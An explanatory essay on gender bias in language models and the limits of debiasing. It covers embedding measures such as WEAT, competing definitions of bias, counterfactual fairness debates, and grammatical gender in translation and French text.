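# The limits of algorithmic debiasing for gender bias in language models

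## How a language model learns gender from text

A language model is a program trained to predict words in text. Given the opening "The nurse said that", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It can write a letter or answer a question by repeatedly picking a word from these probabilities. It can also produce numbers that summarise a text, called features, for use in other programs such as search engines and résumé screeners. The model learns which words, jobs and traits go with which gender from its training text, not from rules written by programmers. Many of these links are ones its makers don't want, such as nurses with women and captains with men. Researchers call these unwanted links gender bias, and attempts to remove them by technical means debiasing.

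Research on gender bias in language processing grew quickly from about 2015. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that most treat gender as two categories and study English or a few other well-documented languages. Researchers therefore know a good deal about "he" and "she" in English but much less about other genders and languages.

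### Words as lists of numbers

The earliest detailed evidence comes from word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers, that represents a word. The algorithm learns these numbers from which words appear near each other in text, without using definitions. Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, moves a small window along the text and adjusts each word's numbers until they predict the neighbouring words well. GloVe, another method, first counts how often words occur near one another across the whole body of text, then fits vectors to the counts. Both methods give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. For example, "doctor" and "surgeon" get similar vectors because both appear near "hospital" and "patient", even if they seldom appear in the same sentence.

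Counting how often words appear together is simpler than comparing word vectors, but the counts are misleading. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, points out that a tally of words sharing a sentence would treat "he went to the doctor" as evidence of a male doctor. Counts also reflect reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is expected. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) notes that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", so a naive count would make nursing a male occupation. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "woman" than to "man", because it depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears and how closely they resemble the contexts of "woman".

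Closeness here usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose each word had a vector of two numbers, with "nurse" at (3, 4), "woman" at (4, 3) and "man" at (5, 0), all of length 5. The cosine of "nurse" with "woman" would be 24/25, or 0.96, and with "man" it would be 15/25, or 0.6.

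Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scaling the result to length 1 gives a gender direction g. The dot product w · g, called the projection of w onto g, measures how far a word's vector w extends in that direction. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto g, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. The ordering correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was. It correlated at 0.81 with the ordering from GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, so neither the word2vec algorithm nor the news articles can account for all of the bias.

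A program can also use subtraction to solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", it computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, "queen". This works because the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to x" with "nurse".

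Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, so the proportion of stereotypes matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 word pairs that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he", and asked ten people to rate each pair. At least five raters judged 72 pairs, such as "sister" and "brother", to be appropriate. At least five judged 29 pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", to be stereotypical, which is about a fifth of the total.

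"Queen" has definitional gender because being female is part of its meaning, while "nurse" has only a stereotypical association with women. A word's closeness to "she" or "he" in an embedding does not show which kind of gender it has. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 100 words that people considered gendered by definition and 100 that people considered gendered by stereotype, then guessed each word's gender by whether its vector was nearer to "she" or "he". The guess was right for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. They also found a different direction in the embedding that separates words gendered by definition from gender-neutral words. Anyone who wants to remove stereotypes but keep definitional gender can therefore use the embedding to help decide which words to leave unchanged.

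### A test for associations

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a statistical test for bias in word embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when a pairing matches associations they already hold. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction time.

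The test needs four lists of words. For the career and family version, X holds eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and Y eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa). A holds eight career words, among them "executive", "salary" and "office", and B eight family words, among them "home", "parents" and "wedding". Each name w receives a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

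A positive score puts the name nearer to career than to family. The effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together]

The effect size, d, cannot exceed 2, and reaches 2 only when all the male names share one score and all the female names share another. Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.81 with GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and 1.89 with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. To check whether chance could explain the gap between male and female names, the test compares it with the gaps from all 12,870 ways of splitting the sixteen names into two groups of eight. No more than about one in a thousand of these splits gave a larger gap. Female terms also lay nearer to the arts than to mathematics (d = 1.06) or science (d = 1.24).

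The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. The human version of the career test, with some 39,000 participants, gave an effect size of 0.72. The figure for the word vectors is more than twice that, but the two can't be compared directly as measures of sexism because, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of the WEAT are words. Its standard deviation describes the spread among sixteen names, so a small gap in cosine similarity can produce a large effect size if the names in each group cluster tightly. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) raises a stronger objection, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

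Researchers have since applied the test to many languages besides English. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used translated word lists on 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 language collections from the web, and found stronger stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) found that the gender associations in a language's statistics strongly predict the implicit associations of its speakers. This correlation cannot show whether the language shapes its speakers or they shape the language.

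### Facts about work, and something more

Text also carries facts about which jobs women and men do. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by their closeness to female terms, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each job in American labour statistics for 2015. So the numbers that put "nurse" near "woman" encode both a stereotype and fairly accurate information about employment.

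Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, examined whether the gender associations of occupations change as the share of women in them changes. They used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on books and other American English of that decade, and scored each occupation by its average distance from words for women minus its average distance from words for men. In every decade, the scores correlated significantly with the share of women in each occupation, taken from census figures, and a given score corresponded to about the same share whichever decade it came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more of these occupations, the average association with men weakened.

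Women's share of an occupation accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scores in the weakest decade, and about 50% for present-day Google News vectors. Part of the remaining variation is noise, but part is systematic. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men. Garg and colleagues also removed what employment figures could explain from both the modern scores and people's ratings of how stereotyped each job is, and found that the remainders correlated at 0.81. An embedding trained on ordinary text therefore reflects both the labour market and stereotypes that go beyond it, so saying that the vectors are "just reflecting reality" is an incomplete defence of them.

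Such associations were already appearing in products. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned two gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

### Words in context

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so "plumber" has the same numbers in every sentence. Later models compute a new vector each time a word appears. In a transformer, the design behind BERT (a 2018 model that fills in missing words) and today's chat assistants, each word starts as a stored vector and passes through a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other words available to it. By the last layer, "plumber" has a different representation in "She is a plumber" than in "He is a plumber", and the model makes its prediction from these contextual representations.

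In principle, a pronoun in a sentence can override a gender association that a model learned from its training text. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this by training a Dutch BERT from scratch and saving copies during training. For each copy, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict gender from the model's internal representations. Probes could clearly detect gender from around the twentieth pass through the training text. The researchers then gave the model short sentences such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber" and checked whether the probe classified the profession as male or female. The result was correct far more often for stereotypical pairings than for unstereotypical ones, and generic job titles tended to be classified as male even when the sentence was plainly about a woman. Dutch grammar may be partly responsible, because many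 of its generic titles are historically the male forms. The study also tested only one model, on very short sentences.

Context can also influence a model's answers about gender too strongly. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on passages that mention something associated with women or men but unconnected to the person described. Female-associated concepts raised the share of answers identifying the person as female from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, an incidental mention had 73% of the effect of tying the concept directly to the person. Although one experiment measures an internal representation and the other an answer, both suggest that reading words in context does not by itself remove the associations found in fixed vectors.

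### Pretraining and post-training

A modern assistant learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but is not trained to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically have it imitate good answers first, then train it to favour answers that raters preferred, and finally reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.

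In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when language models learn stereotypes. They tested more than 780 model copies saved at different points in training, using pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 means no preference. In a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, the score rose fastest within the first 7% or so of pretraining, at about the time that general language skill was levelling off. The overall score then stayed roughly flat through post-training.

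Yahia and colleagues also compared each model's preferences with its own training text. For every sentence pair, they calculated how much more often the stereotyped words occur together than chance would predict, and did the same for the alternative wording. A freshly initialised model showed no relation between these figures and its preferences. By step 2,000 the relation was significant, and it persisted. They conjecture that a model learns stereotypes from the same signal as language, since both consist of words that tend to occur together. The timing and correlation are consistent with this but cannot prove it, and the scores combine gender with race, religion and other categories. If the conjecture holds, the model doesn't store stereotypes separately, where they could be removed on their own.

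Averages can stay stable while results on gender change. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the newer OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender was not specified. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model made the worker a woman.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, concluded from the early evidence that prejudice is "impossible to eliminate purely algorithmically". It argued that only harmful consequences distinguish a prejudice from any other regularity in language. Engineers have still tried to remove it, in three ways. One is to rebalance the training text, for instance by adding copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. Another is to penalise or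 block skewed associations while the model learns or when it answers. The third is to edit the trained model's numbers, for instance by subtracting from the vector for "nurse" whatever part of it lies along the line between "he" and "she".

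## What counts as gender bias

Engineers can't remove gender bias from a model until someone decides which of its associations with gender count as bias. Researchers use "bias" to mean at least five things: any association with gender, a stereotype, a skew in how often women appear, a departure from the actual shares of men and women in the workforce, and different treatment of people who differ only in gender. A change to a model can reduce one of these and increase another.

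### Five uses of the word

In the broadest sense, gender bias is any association with gender. This includes the link between "nurse" and "woman", but also the link between "queen" and "woman", which holds by definition, and many harmless ones. The blogger Jessica gives yoga as an example in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024). Women in Western countries probably do more yoga than men, so a model that links yoga with women has learned something useful. Men in many countries have also worked outside the home more often than women, and a model without this association would be worse at writing about history.

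Most objections to a model's associations concern stereotypes, generalisations about women or men that people apply to individuals whether or not they fit. A stereotype can be flattering and still do harm. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that associating women with "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens their association with "professional". A stereotype can also be true on average, since most nurses are women. Accuracy alone therefore can't separate stereotypes from harmless associations.

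Counting women is easier than identifying stereotypes, but people who count the same stories can still disagree about whether they are biased. Stańczak and Augenstein define under-representation as the "disproportionately low representation" of a group, without specifying the right proportion. Someone who compares a model's output with the whole population will expect about half the plumbers in its stories to be women. Someone who compares it with the workforce will object only if women are rarer among the plumbers in the stories than among real plumbers. These are the third and fourth uses of the word "bias".

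Stańczak and Augenstein also give a common definition of gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment based on gender. Under this definition, the comparison is between individuals. Jessica's post discusses a test by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, in which a model writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then chooses who should lead a workshop on home and who should lead one on management. A typical answer gives the home workshop to Julia. One reader of the post objected that few men would want to run such a workshop, so a slight preference for a woman's name is probably not bias. That argument relies on what men and women prefer in general, but the model had no information about Julia and Ben except their names and their marriage.

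### One hundred stories

Suppose 20% of the people in some occupation are women. A user asks a model for 100 short stories, each about someone in that occupation, and doesn't mention gender. Let W be the number of stories about women and M the number about men.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about workers in an occupation where 20% of workers are women, and each story's main character is either a woman or a man. Parity requires 50 women, while matching labour statistics requires 20. No batch of stories can meet both targets, and the combined miss is always at least 30 women. A compromise of 35 women, for example, misses each target by 15. The targets coincide only in an occupation with as many women as men.

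Chance variation is too small to hide the conflict. A model that makes each character a woman with probability 0.2 will write between 12 and 28 women in more than 95% of batches. With a probability of 0.5, it will write between 40 and 60 women in about the same share of batches.

Invariance is a different kind of standard. A model satisfies it if swapping the character's gender leaves the rest of the story unchanged, so that women are as skilled, as well paid and as often the hero as men. This fixes no number of women. A rough check is to compare how often something happens to the women and to the men, such as a promotion:

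| Stories | Characters promoted | Parity | Labour statistics | Equal portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women, 50 men | 15 women, 35 men | Met | 30 women too many | Not met: 30% against 70% |
| 20 women, 80 men | 10 women, 40 men | 30 women too few | Met | Met: 50% each |
| 20 women, 80 men | 4 women, 40 men | 30 women too few | Met | Not met: 20% against 50% |

Stories about women and men can differ in other ways even when promotion rates are equal. A stricter check is to run two versions of the same prompt, one about a woman and one about a man, many times each, because the model's word choice is partly random.

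Another reader of Jessica's post used chief executives to show how parity can clash with labour statistics. People would call a model biased if it made 85 out of 100 successful chief executives men, yet by the reader's figures women lead only about 15% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The reader added that nobody wants a model to report that no children die of malnutrition, although that is how the world ought to be. The comparison works for factual questions but less well for fiction, because a story about one chief executive implies nothing about the rest, and only many stories together can give a misleading picture.

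An unadjusted model does not meet the labour-statistics standard either. A third reader replied that a model learns from whatever text was available, which represents neither the actual world nor the one people want. Garg and colleagues found that word vectors lean towards men even where employment is equal. A developer who wants 20 women in 100 stories may have to adjust the model to get them, and also has to choose a country and year for the statistics.

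A model could avoid the choice by writing "they" in every story. W and M would then both be zero, so W = M and W = 0.2 × (W + M) would both hold. If the standards instead require fixed counts of 50 women or 20 women, the model fails both.

When the model writes "they", it no longer assigns a gender the user left unspecified or treats everyone as either a woman or a man. But the stories then contain no identifiable women. Stańczak and Augenstein describe a harm called ex-nomination, in which a group becomes the norm because nobody names it, as when people say "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman. If readers picture a man whenever a story mentions a captain, "they" does little to correct them. The model's associations also remain, and can affect the story when a user asks for a female captain or a translation into a language whose job titles have masculine and feminine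 forms.

### An irrelevant attribute that changes a judgement

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) defines bias more generally, as the influence of causally irrelevant attributes on a model's internal reasoning about a person's capabilities. An attribute is causally irrelevant to competence if, for people with the same profession and education, it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of their expertise. Fuentes and Mueller class gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, and profession, education and whether someone is a child or an adult as relevant.

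In symbols, let J(p, e, g) be the model's judgement of a person with profession p, education e and gender g. The model is free of gender bias in this sense if

J(p, e, woman) = J(p, e, man)

for every profession and every level of education. One of their example prompts asks how to reverse a linked list, a basic programming exercise, and adds "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." Replacing "woman" with "man" should leave the model's estimate of the user's expertise where it was. Because the definition covers the estimate as well as the answer, a model can be biased even when its answers look the same, which is what their experiment on expertise investigates.

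The definition is harder to apply when the prompt gives no profession. Men outnumber women four to one in the occupation from the story example, so if the population is half women, a randomly chosen man is four times as likely as a randomly chosen woman to work in that occupation. An assessor who knows only someone's gender and reasons from labour statistics will expect more expertise from a man. Fuentes and Mueller count this difference as bias too, although the profession is no longer fixed. There is a good case for this on grounds of fairness, since a woman with a technical question deserves as good an answer as a man, but an assessor could accept that and still think the statistical estimate rational.

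The equation resembles a legal test for discrimination. In *Causality*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl drew on an American court ruling about employment, according to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World. The court held that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

### Can everything else stay the same?

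In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny that anyone can switch a person's gender and hold everything else fixed. They begin with a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place.

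Pearl represents the case as a diagram with three arrows. One runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission, representing discrimination by the admissions staff. To measure this discrimination, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes only the applicant's sex. The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that someone could change without affecting the others.

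Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex, as a social status, is not separate from such patterns. That "math is a male-y thing", as they put it, is part of what being a man or a woman currently means. They compare sex with religion. Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so attending it does not cause someone to be Catholic in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. If all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, the religion itself would have changed, but a modular diagram would show "Catholic" as the same category with one altered effect.

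They also argue that these patterns explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes do not affect which subjects people study or how others rank them. If they did, rejecting people for their earlobes would start to resemble rejecting women. An analyst who isolates the "direct effect of sex" therefore sets aside the facts that make the effect objectionable. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made a similar case about race, calling discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, urge similar caution about race and gender in machine learning.

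The difficulty arises even in simple sentences. In a crew of five drawn at random from an occupation that is 20% women, the chance of exactly one woman is about 41%, and the chance of exactly one man is about 0.6%. Swapping the gendered words turns "She was the only woman on the crew" into "He was the only man on the crew", which describes a situation 64 times rarer. A model that continued both sentences in the same way would fail to reflect the occupation's gender ratio.

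Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests never needed to switch the category. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and counted the callbacks. They changed a signal of race without changing the applicant's race. Employers have to recognise the signal, so the researchers surveyed people about the names and dropped some, such as Jerome, that are disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not perceive that way.

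Weinberger compares résumé tests for discrimination to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value people place on authenticity is a social convention. Weinberger argues that a résumé test can likewise detect racial discrimination even if race is socially constructed. The paper is about race, but Weinberger notes that gender raises the same problem.

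This reply suits language models well because they receive only text about the applicant. An experimenter can replace "Ben" with "Julia" and leave every other word of the résumé unchanged.

Testing for gender bias by changing a person's gender requires deciding what else to change. Weinberger concedes this for the case of an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would have kept a woman with a husband, which suggests discrimination by sex. The employer would also have fired a woman with a wife, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. We can't tell from facts about the employee which comparison is right. A program that swaps gendered words has the same problem with "he and his husband". It can write "she and her husband", which keeps the spouse the same, or "she and her wife", which keeps the couple same-sex.

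Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, raise the further difficulty that a signal can change how people see everything around it. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where onlookers watch a woman mutter and wave a stick. If she wears a pointy hat and has warts, the onlookers see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise, they see a woman talking to herself. An experimenter who changes only her appearance therefore changes what the stick-waving means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black.

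A transformer can represent "led the team" differently after "Julia" than after "Ben". An experimenter who changes only the name on a résumé may therefore also change how the model represents the rest of the text.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that testing for discrimination is impossible, but they want researchers to state what they think the category involves and what treatment they consider fair. Weinberger accepts that a test of signals does not settle whether a difference in treatment is wrong. For language models, a swap test can show that a gendered word changed the output, but whether it should have is a separate judgement. A model should give women and men different answers when it recommends cancer screenings, but not when it decides whom to interview for an office job.

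### Who is harmed, and how

Researchers often leave that judgement unstated. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing, 54 of them about word embeddings or contextual representations. They recorded each paper's reason for treating bias as a problem and what its technique measured or reduced. About 16% gave only a vague reason or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often because they focused on system performance.

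The review distinguishes two broad kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty papers cited stereotyping as a motivation, and 58 proposed techniques to measure or reduce it. Many papers measured stereotypes and justified the work by speculating about how those stereotypes might affect a résumé filter.

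Blodgett and colleagues found this especially common in work on embeddings. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning that sexist embeddings risk "introducing biases of various types into real-world systems". The warning may well be right, but it doesn't specify which systems would be affected, who would be harmed, or how. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. They do not think every paper needs a hiring experiment, but they argue that authors should state their concern about representational harms directly instead of relying on effects they have not measured.

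"Language (Technology) is Power" (Blodgett et al., 2020) counts both stereotyping and language that "misrepresents the distribution of different social groups in the population" as representational harms. These can conflict. If women make up 20% of an occupation, a batch of stories about 50 women and 50 men in that job may weaken a stereotype, but it misstates the share of women in the job.

Some filters for offensive posts rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Blodgett and colleagues credit two papers with explaining the harms this could cause: readers may think worse of the dialect, platforms may remove its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Gender bias can also cause different kinds of harm. A résumé screener that ranks women lower can keep particular applicants from getting an interview. A story generator that makes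 every engineer a man doesn't affect any particular applicant this way, but it does harm by shaping what readers expect of engineers. A debiasing method that fixes the stories may not help the applicants ranked by the screener.

Anyone who claims to have debiased a model therefore has to say which standard they used. A developer who retrains a model to write 50 women in 100 stories instead of 20 has removed a skew by the standard of parity but created one by the standard of labour statistics. Someone would still have to compare the stories to find out whether the model portrays women and men equally. OLMo 3 became more likely to write workers as women during post-training, and whether that made it less biased depends on the occupation and the standard.

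## What job titles and other words convey about gender

Pronouns are the easiest gendered words to find and change. Nouns, verb endings and turns of phrase convey gender too, and a program that swaps or deletes only pronouns leaves these in place. Some are much stronger evidence of gender than others. "Waitress" means a woman, while "nurse" only leads many readers to expect one, and "humanitarian" in a recommendation letter makes it slightly more likely that the candidate is a woman.

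### Pairs, defaults and marked forms

English has pairs of nouns that differ in gender by definition, such as "brother" and "sister" or "waiter" and "waitress". Both "brother" and "sister" specify a gender. "Waitress" refers only to women, but a restaurant that advertises for waiters will usually consider women as well as men. "Actor" can likewise mean a man who acts or anyone who acts, depending on the context.

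It is hard to say when a job title misgenders someone. For *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto et al., 2025), annotators checked sentences about workers that language models had completed. The paper's example of misgendering is "she is a concrete placer and she aspires to be a foreman", on the grounds that the word for a woman is "forewoman". Many English speakers would call a woman a foreman, so a less strict annotator could give the same model a better score.

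Many readers picture a man when they read "surgeon" or "captain", although neither word specifies gender. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make this kind of assumption. They collected 640 short English texts from 100 native speakers. Each text referred to its main character by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs" or a family word such as "husband". In April 2025, the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier.

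When the original text contained "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in under 5% of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, they often supplied a gender, adding "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", they used "he" more often than "she". They also supplied a gender for some of the writers. One person described straying into a national park while hunting, without mentioning their own gender, and GPT-4o turned this into a story about a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation.

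Because of reporting bias, people mention gender mainly when it differs from a job's default, as in "male nurse". Linguists call such phrases marked. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez point out that most research on social bias in language models equates bias with stereotypes, and propose reporting bias as another way to study social attitudes.

Surprise may be only part of the reason people write "male nurse". *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) set out to test two hypotheses on large collections of text. The first is that people mention a worker's gender when it is unusual for the job, as they would mention that a banana was blue. The second is that people think of women as "having gender" more than men do, so jobs done mostly by women bring gender to mind and people use both "male" and "female" more often when writing about them. Either hypothesis would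 explain frequent use of "male nurse". But if the first is correct, "female carpenter" should be common relative to "male carpenter", whereas if the second is correct, people should seldom mention a carpenter's gender at all.

Language models also label women by gender more than men. Casula and colleagues looked for the words that most distinguished English completions about women from those about men and from those using "they". "Woman" was among the top five words for women in eight of the nine models. "Man" was not among the top five words for men in any model, but "person" was in four. The prompts had already indicated the worker's gender with "she" or "he", so "woman" was no more necessary than "man".

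### Masculine words for everyone

In French, "les étudiants" can mean a group of male students or students of any gender, while "les étudiantes" can only mean women. Linguists call the inclusive use of a masculine word a masculine generic. An old-fashioned English example is "he" in "the reader may skip this chapter if he wishes".

Experiments suggest that readers don't take masculine generics as neutral, even though they are meant to. In a 2008 study by Gygax and colleagues, people read about a group of workers and then judged whether a sentence mentioning women or men could follow. English speakers relied on stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, tended to expect men even for jobs that people associate with women.

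Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, counted masculine generics in French answers from six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They built a database of more than 16,000 French nouns for people and excluded questions and answers about particular men, since a masculine noun for a particular man is not generic. The models answered 10,000 everyday questions without masculine generics and 4,556 questions with them. On average, 27.57% of answers contained a masculine generic when the question had none, and 78.55% did when it had one.

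Part of this jump comes from the topics, because many answers to the questions without masculine generics didn't mention people at all. Among those that did, about 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic. The share of nouns for people that were masculine generics is a better measure of the question's influence. It was 54% to 59%, depending on the model, when the question had no masculine generic and 77% to 80% when it had one.

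French people often use masculine generics too. Doyen and Todirascu applied the same count to two sets of human answers. Masculine generics made up 61% of the nouns for people in answers by French Wikipedia users and 65% in answers written by volunteers for an open chatbot project, a higher share than in any model's answers to questions without masculine generics. However, the volunteers' answers were the least likely to contain any masculine generic at all. Explicitly inclusive forms, such as "il ou elle" ("he or she"), were rare in every set of answers, at fewer than one per hundred nouns for people.

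A model that writes "les étudiants" for a mixed group is following ordinary French usage. If readers picture men, the model still under-represents women, but to prevent this, a developer would have to make it write differently from most French speakers.

### Languages that require a gender

English job titles rarely show gender, whereas German has "Krankenschwester" for a female nurse and "Krankenpfleger" for a male one. In Polish, even verbs can show the speaker's gender. A man who has vacuumed says "odkurzyłem" and a woman says "odkurzyłam". GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a test of 24 language models on 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. The models linked feminine forms most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and masculine forms with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Larger models had stronger biases.

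Translators often have to choose a gender that the original text doesn't specify. "The actor" can become "l'acteur" or "l'actrice" in French, and if the English gives no clue, neither is wrong. Showing that a system is biased therefore requires a pattern across many translations. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, looked for such patterns in translations from English into French and Greek. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 9,805 short texts covering all 436 occupations in an international classification. Experts discarded any text that revealed a worker's gender. Six systems then translated the texts, and Claude labelled the gender of each translated job title with at least 98% accuracy in both languages.

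Their measure compares the share of masculine translations, p, with a reference share, r:

score = (p − r) / r

The reference can be parity or labour statistics, two of the standards described in the previous section. For parity, r is 0.5. Google Translate scored 0.92 in French, so p = 0.5 × 1.92 = 0.96, or 96% of its gendered translations were masculine. With French labour statistics as the reference, it scored 0.89, so the share of masculine forms was almost twice the share of men in those jobs. The lowest share of masculine forms for any system was 79%, in Greek.

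The systems also varied gender very little within an occupation. On average, a system gave the same gender to more than 80% of the texts in 374 of the 436 occupations, and to every text in 293.

To see whether stereotypes explained the choices, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues grouped occupations by how masculine or feminine people had rated them in a 1975 study. Converting their scores into percentages gives the following shares of masculine translations:

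| System | Language | Stereotypically male jobs | Neutral jobs | Stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | French | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Google Translate | Greek | 99.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 | French | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | Greek | 98.5% | 97.5% | 48% |

The systems are almost as likely to use masculine forms for a neutral job as for a stereotypically male one, so they default to masculine forms except for jobs that people associate with women. The exception does not always cover jobs held mostly by women. Most systems used masculine forms in over 80% of French translations about administrative and specialised secretaries, although women made up more than 90% of that occupation in France in 2023.

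A masculine translation doesn't necessarily mean that the worker is a man, because the masculine form can be generic. The scores can't distinguish between the two uses, but the difference may not matter much to a reader who pictures a man either way.

Models can get a worker's gender wrong even when the text gives it. Casula and colleagues gave nine models the start of a sentence, such as "la farmacista è considerata" ("the pharmacist is considered"), where the Italian shows that the pharmacist is a woman. The English prompts used "he", "she" or "they". Two annotators checked 4,500 completions. The models changed the worker's gender in 0.33% of the English completions and 36.6% of the Italian ones. They never misgendered men, and in most of their errors they referred to other workers as men.

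The Italian error rate for women also includes gender-neutral spellings such as "avvocat*" (lawyer), which are uncommon in ordinary text. Italian also has more opportunities for error because adjectives and participles must agree with the noun. But the models had trouble with ordinary feminine titles too, treating 12.3% of them as names for something abstract, such as a business, compared with 1.9% of masculine titles. One reason may be that some Italian feminine job titles share an ending with words for machines, such as "lavatrice" (washing machine).

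These problems can affect people looking for work or choosing what to study. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) tested the kind of pretrained models that companies use in job-matching software. It compared rankings for masculine and feminine job titles in four languages and found gender bias. *Beyond Names* (2026) found that grammatical gender alone shifted the courses of study that models recommended. Up to 76% of the bias found with a person's name was also present without it. Deleting the name from an application written in a language with grammatical gender may therefore do little to reduce bias.

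### Gender in phrasing

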